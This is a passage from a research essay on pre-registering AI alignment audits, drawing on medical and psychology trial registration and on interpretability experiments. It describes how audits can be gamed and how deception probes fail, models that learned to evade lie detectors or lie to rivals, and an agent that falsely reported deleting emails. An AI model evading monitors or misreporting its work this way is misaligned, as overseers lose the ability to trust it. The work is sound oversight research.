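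In the other, the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails, and starts again with another random idea from the list. Since 18% of models pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average. The model that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, the same as if it had passed on the first attempt, because each model takes the test once under the same rule and retraining produces aligned and misaligned models in the original proportion. By contrast, running extra analyses on the same model mostly helps misaligned models, raising their pass rate from 10% to 41%, because the pass rate of aligned models was already high.

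The 50% figure assumes that ideas are drawn at random, but developers look at which attempts scored best and adjust the next one. Over many attempts, they may come to select for whatever passes the test. This pressure is weaker than training on the test directly, but it shifts the probability in the same direction.

Replies to MacDermott also questioned the assumption that each attempt has an independent 10% chance. Successive training runs may differ in only a few settings, and the ideas behind them come from people who read each other's work. Alignment may be fairly easy, with many of the ideas working, or hard, with almost none working, so each failure would be evidence that the other ideas will fail too.

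Suppose the list is equally likely to be decent, with 20% of attempts giving an aligned model, or worthless, with none doing so. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that the list is worthless, so a model that passes after many failures is less likely to be aligned. The probability is 34% after five failures, 19% after ten and 3% after twenty.

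If the developer published only the last audit, readers would see the same clean result in all four cases. If it registered every attempt before the audit and reported every outcome, readers could tell a first-time pass from a pass on the twenty-first try. The developer could also better judge whether its training methods work, which might be more useful than the audit result for any one model.

Another reply is that training on the test is sometimes justified. The probability that a model is aligned after a pass depends on both the base rate and the likelihood ratio, and training on the test can raise the base rate while sharply lowering the likelihood ratio. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, the probability after a pass would be 60%, higher than the 50% from retraining. If it raised the share only to 30%, retraining would be better. Developers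 can't easily find out which case they are in, because the test they would have used to check no longer works. They may also be unable to afford many retries, and a developer with the money for one large training run might reasonably care more about its chance of success than about keeping the test informative.

### What a fixed protocol cannot repair

Registration can't improve a weak method. When the Bird Labs model was given its instructions for non-paying customers, the probe flagged lies no more often than honest answers. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind, however early the auditors registered the test. Even an informative method may add little evidence. If 1% of training attempts gave aligned models, and those were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass would raise the probability of alignment to only about 2%. Several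 such methods can together give strong evidence if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios then multiply.

The detection rate may also be unknown. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a formula for audits that add the failures they uncover to the ones already on record. If auditors count 900 good outcomes and uncover 10 failures, the raw score is about 99%. If they find only one failure in ten, there were about 100 failures, and the true score is about 90%. Auditors can make this correction only if they know the detection rate. Otherwise, they can treat the raw score only as an upper limit.

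This gets worse if detection declines as models grow, which is plausible, according to the paper, for behaviour that selection has favoured because it evades audits. The audited score can then stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. A developer that reused one registered protocol for several generations of models could report clean results throughout. Running the planted-flaw controls again on each new model would catch some of the decline in detection.

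A third problem is that the developer may have trained the model against the audit method. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers learn little at the end of training from a measure they used during it, because even a misaligned model will by then look good on that measure. The post describes experiments by the research group FAR, which trained models with a lie detector in the loop. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Training against a detector therefore doesn't always teach evasion, but an auditor who used the same detector afterwards would have trouble telling the two outcomes apart.

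A closely related method may also be compromised. The post quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who expects that if a developer trains against one frozen probe, auditors can probably still train a fresh probe at the end and learn something from it. He is more worried about developers that retrain the probe about every hundred steps, since the model may then stop representing the property in any form a probe can detect. A useful protocol would therefore list every measure the developer used in training, including those used only to choose between checkpoints.

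Registration also does not prevent a model from recognising the audit and behaving differently during it. The detection rate from the planted-flaw models is for models that don't do this, and the rate could be far lower for a model that does.

### Does the date of a choice matter?

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether and why registration makes evidence stronger. The statistical case for it rests on severity. According to Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. MacDermott's single test would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, but an auditor who picks the cleanest of five such tests would catch one only 59% of the time, so the same clean result comes from a less severe test. Registration lets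 outsiders work out which test the model faced.

A test can be severe without a plan. Mayo gives the example of searching a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA. The investigators had no suspect in mind, but a match is still strong evidence because the test almost never matches the wrong person. Similarly, if auditors happen to find an internal feature that represents deceiving the user, and switching it off stops the deception, it hardly matters that they didn't pre-register a search for it. A clean result is harder to defend this way. Failing to find a match clears everyone in the database only if the test almost never misses, and few interpretability methods are nearly that reliable.

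In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi connects registration to the older question of whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. Philosophers call the second case accommodation. Ronald Giere held that accommodated facts give a theory no support, because they never had a chance to refute it. The same problem arises when an auditor sets the threshold just above the finished model's highest score, because the model could not have failed.

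Other philosophers think that prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. Patrick Maher imagined one person who correctly predicts 99 coin flips and another who merely reports them afterwards. Both then predict that the next flip will be heads. Maher argued that we should trust the first person, because the 99 successes show a reliable method. Choi points out that we can judge a method's reliability only if we see its failures too, and a registry makes them easier to see. The same applies to a developer's record of audited training runs.

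Marc Lange emphasized whether the results form a coherent whole or an arbitrary collection. Choi adapts one of Lange's examples to show how omitting results can hide this difference. In the example, a report describes 20 coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, but the registered plan was for 35 flips, and the researchers left out the 15 that broke the pattern. An auditor would be doing the same thing by planning 200 conversations and reporting only the 120 in which nothing concerning happened. Readers could detect the omission only by checking the plan.

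John Worrall asks whether someone needed the data to settle something the theory left open. The same question helps with a threshold recipe. The auditors need the finished model's scores on harmless texts to calculate the threshold, so those scores can't count as evidence that the model is safe. The scores on the audit conversations still can, because the auditors didn't use them to set the threshold.

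People who accept the likelihood principle deny that plans affect evidence. They hold that the evidence from an experiment depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, so it makes no difference whether the researchers planned to stop at 200 conversations or stopped there because they liked the result. Mayo objects that researchers who can stop at will are more likely to reach a misleading conclusion.

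Both positions are partly right about audits. Suppose the auditors keep adding conversations until the evidence favours alignment by nine to one. As Mayo argues, a misaligned model gets more chances to reach that mark the longer they continue. But if the auditors have the right probabilities, its total chance of ever reaching the mark is at most one in nine. A conventional significance test has no such limit, and someone who keeps testing will eventually get a significant result. In a real audit the limit is less reassuring, because it depends on a detection rate that the auditors know only roughly, and on their reporting every conversation. *The Torture of Straw Men*, a reply to critics of reform, likewise holds that data-dredging differs from foresight in both Bayesian and conventional statistics.

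### The critics' case

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the underlying theory. Registering a test does little to improve a poor match, and Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect that it will lead researchers to better theories. If a probe meant to detect deception actually detects nervous phrasing, registering every detail of it would not help.

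Donkin and Szollosi, two of the critics, go further in *Unpacking the Disagreement*. They think good arguments should count equally whether someone thought of them before or after the experiment. An explanation invented after seeing the data can still face a real test if it implies something beyond the data it was meant to explain.

Suppose a probe raises seven alarms and the auditors suggest afterwards that it is reacting to role play. If they are right, the probe should also fire on harmless role play and stay silent when they repeat the seven conversations without the role play. They can check both, and the answer doesn't depend on when they thought of the explanation. But if they try a dozen such explanations and keep the one that survives, they are again choosing the cleanest of many analyses.

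Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?*, doubts that a dated plan helps readers judge credibility once researchers have given clear rationales for their current hypotheses and analyses. Rationales would help in an audit, but the five analyses in the table are equally good, and an auditor could honestly defend any of them. The probability still falls to 21% because the auditor used the results to choose between them. A reader who examined the rationale for the published analysis would find nothing wrong with it. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, which defends the practice, presents reducing unnoticed flexibility as its main benefit. Here, both the reader and the auditor could easily miss that flexibility.

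Donkin and Szollosi, who are critics of registration, favor open argument instead. They want researchers to share what they observed so that rivals can test other explanations, and they think most researchers would do so if they understood the reasons. That could work for a model with public weights, because any critic can run the other four analyses. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, and the people who can usually work for the developer. The case for a dated protocol is therefore strongest when outsiders have the least access to the model.

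The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* raises an objection that applies even to honest auditors. If equally justifiable analyses of the same data give different answers, the data can't settle the question, and registering one of the analyses will probably just make people more confident in an arbitrary answer. Jayabahu's small experiment found that a frozen probe and a refitted one can disagree this badly. An auditor who registered only one would never discover the disagreement. Registering both, and counting a disagreement as inconclusive, would answer the objection but make more audits inconclusive.

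### Rigging the plan before registration

Researchers can choose a favourable design before they register even a perfect plan, a practice Maziarz calls pre-hacking. A drug company might work out which patients benefit most and register a trial that enrols only them. Or it might compare the drug with a plain sugar pill rather than a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. Either trial could follow its registered plan exactly.

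Maziarz is mainly concerned with academic fields where many teams compete to publish something new, whereas a final audit has a single team that may prefer an unremarkable result. The paper does mention null-hacking, in which researchers use their freedom to make an effect disappear. It cites a 2024 study of economics papers by Dreber and colleagues, who found signs of selective reporting in tests where the researchers wanted to show no effect. This evidence comes from economics rather than AI auditing, but it is more relevant to a false all-clear than the usual evidence about exaggerated findings.

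AI auditors can do much the same by practising on checkpoints. Suppose they try all five analyses on a late checkpoint and register one that came out clean. If every result carries over to the finished model, a misaligned model passes 41% of the time, the same as if the auditors had chosen the analysis after seeing the final results. If each result has an 80% chance of carrying over and is otherwise drawn afresh, a misaligned model passes about 35% of the time, and a model that passes has a 24% probability of being aligned. The pass rate for a misaligned model returns to 10% only if the checkpoint results are unrelated to the finished model's results.

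Registering earlier or disclosing pilot runs would help. Alternatively, the developer could list all five analyses and an outsider could pick one at random. The 10% pass rate would then hold regardless of what the developer had learned from the checkpoint, as long as the developer had not left its toughest methods off the list.

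## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Doctors have been able to register trials on a public website for about 25 years, and psychologists began registering experiments in large numbers about ten years ago. This has produced a long record of what researchers do after they promise to follow a plan. Most of it is observational, so the researchers who registered may differ in other ways from those who didn't. Researchers in both fields are also usually tempted to report effects that don't exist, whereas an AI auditor may be tempted to overlook a real one.

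### How registration became a condition of publication

A 1997 United States law created ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The ICMJE journals announced their rule on advance registration in 2004, and it took effect in 2005. A 2007 law then required registration for many trials in the United States.

Compliance improved slowly. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, cites an estimate that only 21% of randomised trials published between 2005 and 2017 were registered in advance. In the paper's own random sample of 130 trials published in 2024, 53% were registered in advance. The typical delay among late registrations was 632 days.

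Journals often don't enforce their own rule. Of the 60 trials in the 2024 sample that weren't registered in advance, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions explicitly required advance registration. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* found the same problem earlier at five psychiatry journals. Of the 181 trials covered by the rule, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered late.

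Drug companies properly register their trials more often than universities and hospitals do. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a 2025 review of trials that ethics committees had approved, found that 7.8% of industry-sponsored trials lacked proper registration, compared with about a quarter of the others. This is likely because a company needs a regulator's approval to sell its drug, while an academic turned down by one journal can usually find another.

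### Fewer positive results

Large heart trials became much less likely to show a benefit at about the time researchers began registering them. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, the measure by which researchers say they will judge the treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

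Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have claimed a success, not far below the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. In both periods, about 60% of trials used a placebo, which counts against the idea that later trials showed less benefit because they compared new drugs with effective older ones. They accept that improvements in ordinary heart care could explain some of the drop, since they leave less for a new drug to add. The institute also became much more closely involved in running its trials. With 55 trials and so much changing at once, they don't claim that registration caused the drop.

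A change in what the trials measured does not explain the fall in the share that showed a benefit. Roughly half of the early trials measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or artery width, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to prevent. But the share with a benefit also fell among trials that counted such events, from about seven in 14 to one in 21.

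The trials' dates cast more doubt on registration as the explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, some as early as 1991. Investigators must have registered many of them after they had started, though before publishing the results. The institute's closer supervision may therefore have mattered as much as the public registry.

The difference was much smaller in anesthesiology. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* covered 1,070 trials presented at the society's annual conferences. Of those registered in advance, 67% reported a positive result, compared with 73% of the rest, and the gap could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence too, because conference abstracts are short and give little detail about how the researchers chose their outcomes. Still, it is a reason not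 to expect an effect as large as the one in the heart trials.

### Changing the main outcome

Registration lets outsiders see outcome switching, in which researchers replace the main outcome they registered with another after the results are in. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles that had compared registered plans with published papers, covering 6,314 studies. It estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a main outcome.

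That estimate includes some harmless changes, because many of the 70 articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed them. The articles' results also varied so much that a new article could plausibly report anything from 10% to 68%. The problem does not seem to be fading. The review found no trend by year of publication, and Cristea and colleagues found discrepancies in 35% of the trials published in 2024 that had been registered in advance.

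The rate was lower in a sample of cancer drug trials. In *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) examined 216 registered trials published in 2015 that measured something other than survival, such as how long a tumour took to grow. They found outcome switching in 39 trials (18%), and about half of these changes were minor, such as a reworded outcome. The rate was 14% for trials registered in advance and 24% for those registered late, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

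Only 10% of the company-funded cancer trials switched outcomes, compared with 22% of those with non-profit funding. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that companies plan their trials better, but also note that companies may leave unfavourable trials unpublished. A developer might likewise follow its protocol in every audit it publishes and say nothing about the rest.

*Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) examines 101 trials published between 2018 and 2021. Investigators had registered 49 of them after the trial began. Twenty-three trials had switched a main outcome, and none of their articles mentioned the switch. Pellat and colleagues could judge the direction of the switch in 16 cases. It favoured a significant result in six of them, so some of the switching may be carelessness.

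Outcome switching looks more suspicious in other samples. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of gastroenterology trials, found that 32 of 56 switches favoured statistically significant results. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 389 trials in which those with a changed main outcome reported larger treatment effects. Researchers rarely explain the changes. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that 124 of 466 publications had entirely different main outcomes from the registered ones, and that only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

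All these studies examine whether researchers exaggerated a benefit. The closest parallel to an audit that finds no problems is how trials report harms, since a drug's maker would prefer to find none. Only 13 of the 101 colorectal cancer trials reported harms completely, and 39 gave no information about them. Pellat and colleagues measured completeness, so this doesn't show that anyone hid harms. But registering a main outcome evidently did not ensure that readers learned about the other outcomes.

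How a trial defines an outcome can matter as much as which outcome it chooses. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the estimated reduction in the odds of bleeding ranged from 6% to 77%, and the p-value ranged from 0.89 to below 0.001. A registry entry that listed the outcome only as "bleeding" would have been consistent with all eight results.

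### Who compares the plan with the paper

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, and tested whether the journals would correct the papers. It compared each paper with the trial's original protocol, or with its registry entry if the protocol wasn't public. A changed outcome counted as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

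Even so, 58 of the 67 papers (87%) needed a correction. The 67 papers correctly reported 76% of the registered main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes each. The 58 include papers that had only dropped one of a dozen secondary outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues also didn't judge whether the changes affected any conclusion, so the 87% figure reflects sloppy reporting more than misleading results.

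The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 papers, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 80% of its letters, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol, although this had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

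The editors mistakenly defended a paper on a hepatitis C trial by citing results from the fourth week of treatment, when the registered outcome was the patients' condition four weeks after treatment ended. Goldacre and colleagues know of two mistakes of their own among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

A gentler approach is to give peer reviewers the registered plan before publication. Jones, Adams and colleagues tried this at 13 medical journals in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. At a randomly chosen point, each journal started sending reviewers a sheet showing when the trial was registered and what its main outcome was. The published main outcome matched a clear, advance registration in 38% of papers before the change and 40% after it. This is one of the few randomised experiments on the subject, and it suggests that giving reviewers this information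 is not enough to make them act on it.

Giving a reviewer the sole job of comparing the two documents may work better. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a trial run of this with 21 manuscripts at two journals. An 18-item checklist took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial registration, and a simpler list of eight questions took 28 minutes. Authors dealt with most of the comments. The trial run had no comparison group, and two reviewers using the checklist on the same manuscript often disagreed, partly because the registrations were vague.

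### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration in psychology

Psychologists adopted preregistration quickly. The Open Science Framework held 38 preregistrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019. Some psychologists instead write registered reports, whose plans reviewers approve before the study begins. The evidence for registered reports is much stronger than the evidence for preregistration alone.

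The best-known figures come from a 2021 study by Scheel and colleagues, which *Preregistration in practice* summarises. The study found that 96% of results in ordinary psychology papers supported the researchers' hypothesis, compared with 44% in registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers use registered reports to retest findings they already doubt. But a gap this wide probably also reflects pressure on researchers to report successes in ordinary papers.

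*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons that found smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Both grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies. When the paper matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others, the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results. A dated plan alone may therefore change little.

The rules for registered reports are also stricter. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can make only minor changes to an accepted plan, each with the editor's approval. *The Lancet* tried an early version of the format but eventually dropped it, and Bradley and colleagues report its warning that some studies had departed substantially from their plans. Unless editors are willing to enforce the plan, advance acceptance rewards authors for little more than writing a good one.

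Ordinary preregistrations leave many research choices open, as Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) found in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*. They compared two forms on the Open Science Framework. One gave researchers almost no guidance. The other asked 26 detailed questions, and staff checked that researchers had answered them all. They scored 53 plans of each type on how tightly the plan restricted 29 choices, such as how to handle outliers.

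A randomly chosen structured plan would score higher than a randomly chosen unstructured one about three times in four. Neither type settled every choice in advance. Researchers chose which form to use, and many of those who used the structured one were competing for a $1,000 prize, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Pairs of trained coders who read the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

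Researchers can also write a specific plan and not follow it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at the first studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which version was final or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that they didn't fully disclose.

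Departures were most common in the statistical analysis (18 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (17). Many were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. Another excluded four extra people who had ignored the instructions, explained why, and reported that including them did not change the results. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true number of deviations may be higher. But these were the earliest badge-holders, and later researchers may have learned from them.

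In an audit, dropping conversations is the equivalent of excluding participants, and each dropped conversation could remove an alarm. The psychologists had good reason to look careful because they had applied for a badge, but most still changed something without disclosing it.

### Teams with the same data

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but they still have to decide which analysis to use. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found that it did and others found the opposite, though none had an obvious reason to want a particular answer.

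The organisers then tried to trace the differences to the teams' decisions. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the elements the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variation, and about 95% remained unexplained. In an earlier exercise, 29 teams used one dataset to ask whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and their estimates of the odds ranged from slightly lower to almost three times as high. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a third exercise, in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans and no two prepared the data in the same way.

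Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses. The data included six measures of support, in areas such as pensions, housing and health care, so two teams could disagree because they were studying different things. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate the common situation in which researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points apply to an audit. "Does the model deceive users?" is at least as vague as "does immigration reduce support for social policy?", and two competent auditors could turn it into different tests.

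If most of the variation comes from decisions nobody thought to list, a protocol that lists only the obvious ones will leave much of the result open. An auditor can largely avoid this by registering the analysis code along with the description, because the code fixes every small decision, including those the auditor never noticed making. Registering the code doesn't make those decisions right, and a second team's code might still give a different answer.

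Analysis is also becoming much easier to repeat. Balaji and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data. The agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams, and the experimenters could shift these conclusions by changing the model or its persona. An AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports to be methodologically sound. A developer could therefore run dozens of analyses of one audit and choose a favourable one that would pass review.

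### What carries over to an audit of one model

Registration seems to have had the most effect where researchers couldn't alter the record, someone's job was to compare it with the report, the plan was worded precisely, and there was a penalty for ignoring it. A company that owns both the model and the audit records can meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

The dated record is the easiest part to set up, since the developer can publish a hash of the protocol. In medicine, though, ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps the earlier versions of each entry, and ethics committees have files on unregistered trials, so reviewers can count them. No outside body holds a similar list of the audits an AI developer has started and abandoned.

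Outsiders also need a full report to compare with the plan. COMPare was possible because journals had published detailed papers. A one-paragraph statement that a model passed would give outsiders almost nothing to check. Even with good reports, patterns would be hard to detect. Reviewers examined thousands of trials to learn that about a third depart from their registered main outcomes, whereas a developer might publish a handful of audits a year.

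Having someone compare the protocol with the report would take little time. The comparison took between half an hour and seven hours per study in the medical examples, and might take a few days for an interpretability audit because the checker would have to read code. It should happen before the release decision, because mistakes are harder to admit afterwards. Goldacre and colleagues were asking editors to admit mistakes in papers they had already published, and a developer would have even more to lose by admitting to a faulty audit of a model already used by millions of people.

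The checker also needs authority, because the reviewers in the 13-journal experiment were given the facts and little changed. The developer could be required to get the checker's signature before citing the audit as evidence of safety. It could appoint someone from outside and show them the protocol in confidence, since its own employees would probably find it harder to object, though nobody seems to have tested this for audits.

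Precise wording transfers best, because it depends only on the auditors. They can also rehearse the entire analysis on a checkpoint before registering it, which few psychologists can do. The disagreement among Bakker and colleagues' coders suggests a simple test. The auditors could invent several sets of results, give them to two outsiders with the draft protocol, and ask each outsider separately whether the model passes. If the two disagree, the protocol needs rewriting. The auditors should disclose these rehearsals like any other pilot run.

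The penalty for breaking a registered protocol is the hardest part of the system to reproduce in an AI audit. A medical journal can refuse a paper and a drug regulator can refuse a product, and neither works for the researcher. A developer that audits its own model also decides whether to release it, so unless a regulator, a major customer or an independent auditor can step in, the only penalty for breaking the protocol is one the developer imposes on itself. Medical journals have often failed to enforce their registration rule, even though they are independent of the researchers. The better record of industry-sponsored trials suggests that companies follow such rules when someone else controls their access to the market.

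Registered reports rely less on penalties, because journals accept a paper before its results are known, which removes much of the reason to cheat. A developer can't be indifferent to what its audit finds, since an audit that had no effect on the release would be pointless. But it could make the auditors indifferent by hiring an outside team, agreeing on its fee and right to publish before the work starts, and committing to hire it for the next model whatever it finds in this one.

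## Experiments on how far interpretability results depend on the analyst

Auditors with no stake in the result still have to decide what to compare a score with and where to put the threshold. In several recent experiments, researchers changed one such decision and saw a method go from nearly perfect to useless. In others, they planted a flaw in a model and asked auditors who didn't know what it was to find it, to estimate roughly how often a method succeeds. Most of these experiments used small models or artificial tasks, so the exact numbers probably won't hold for a large commercial model, but its auditors would face the same decisions.

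### Findings in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. They had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same mistake in a language model. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. In each layer, they looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some patterns passed the usual 0.05 significance test, and a simple probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

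A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes that result, but not the next one. The researchers trained probes to detect sentiment in 1,000 sentences, using the trained BERT model and 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network scrambles its input but preserves information about the words, so a probe can still learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

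A deception probe could likewise be responding to wording that often accompanies lies. If so, its failure to activate would show only that the conversation looks innocent, which the auditors could have established by reading it. Training the same probe on a randomised copy of the model would help them check whether it is responding only to wording.

An auditor can also dismiss an awkward finding by choosing which comparison to report. If a probe beats guessing but not the random copies, the first comparison supports the alarm and the second does not. Both are legitimate, so the protocol has to name one in advance.

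The pre-registration also has to fix the number of random copies. To get a p-value, the researchers count the copies that score at least as well as the real model, add one, and divide by the number of copies plus one. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.01 with 100 copies and just under 0.05 with 20. With only ten copies it is about 0.09, so an auditor could never report a finding as significant at the 0.05 level, whatever the model contained.

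Fully randomising a very large model and analysing 100 copies would take a lot of computation, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparisons that need less, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations in one layer. Rotation would be a bad choice for the probes in this report because a linear probe refitted with the usual settings makes the same predictions before and after a rotation, so the real model could never beat the rotated version. An auditor could choose this test in good faith without realising that it guarantees a null result.

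Experiments that switch off part of a model have a similar problem. Researchers have found that other parts often compensate, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. An auditor who disables a suspicious feature and sees no difference might conclude that the feature was harmless, when the model had another way to do the same thing. The protocol should let auditors count "nothing changed" as evidence of safety only if they have shown that the same experiment detects a known problem.

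### What honest examples leave undecided

Jayabahu's refitted and frozen probes could give such different results, 0.080 against 0.986, because a probe trained only on honest conversations could be tracking either the true bit or the expected answer. In the secret-bit game, the two are always the same in the honest conversations, which are with allies, and always different in conversations with rivals. A probe that tracks the true bit therefore ranks the rival conversations correctly, and one that tracks the expected answer ranks them backwards.

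The effect was extreme in a version of Google's Gemma model with nine billion weights, which Jayabahu trained with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on last-layer activations from rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth, and the first probe's low score did not show that the model had learned to hide it.

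The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal size. Some of the improvement could come from the extra data, although more ally conversations couldn't have determined which of the two quantities the probe tracked.

This kind of error would lead auditors to miss lies. Auditors can use a truth probe as a lie detector by checking whether the model's answer matches the probe's reading. If the probe is tracking the answer the model intends to give, the two will always match, even when the model lies. The usual check on held-out honest conversations wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would the model's behaviour. Under two of Jayabahu's wordings, the model lied to rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

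Freezing the probe doesn't always work. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes that Jayabahu trained on the original game and then froze scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while probes refitted on it reached 1.000 in the later layers. Auditors who saw the first experiment and registered a rule to always freeze the probe would have been wrong in the second.

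Jayabahu recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive examples where labelled lies exist. Auditors rarely have any from a model that nobody has caught lying. They could produce some by instructing the finished model to lie or by using copies with planted flaws. The protocol could then require the probe to rank these known lies correctly before auditors treat a lack of detections as evidence of honesty. Instructed lies may differ from lies the model tells for its own reasons, so this check could catch a probe that ranks honest statements as more deceptive than lies, but it would not prove that the probe works.

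### One percentage point on the threshold

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email and shopping. They added pressures that made an honest report awkward, such as a fake compliance notice or a corrupted file. An AI judge compared each model's report with a record of the model's actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search quota and deleted no emails, but told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones.

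Zhang and colleagues trained one probe to detect false claims like this and two more to detect evasive wording and important omissions. The false-claim probe ranked real runs by Google's Gemini models almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979, but how many it caught depended heavily on the threshold. The last column of the table gives an illustrative estimate of how often a harmless run of 16 turns, the benchmark's average length, would set off at least one alarm if the turns were independent.

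| False-alarm rate per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught | Runs with any deception caught, all three probes | Harmless 16-turn runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 7 of 39 (18%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 14 of 39 (36%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74%) | 56% |

An auditor could easily defend 1% as the more cautious choice, but here it would miss 30 of the 37 runs.

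The table also shows why the protocol has to state whether it counts turns or runs. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but set the false-alarm rate per turn. A 2% rate per turn could mean alarms in more than a quarter of harmless runs. The true share is probably lower than in the table, since alarms within one run tend to come together. An auditor who switched from counting turns to runs halfway through could make the same probe look precise or unreliable.

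The detection rates are rough because there were only 37 positive runs. The 57% could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%, and the 19% from about 9% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also had no access to Gemini's activations, so they replayed its transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that instead. The probes therefore picked up how GLM represented a misleading report, and a probe on Gemini's own activations could do better or worse.

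### Scores that shift while training continues

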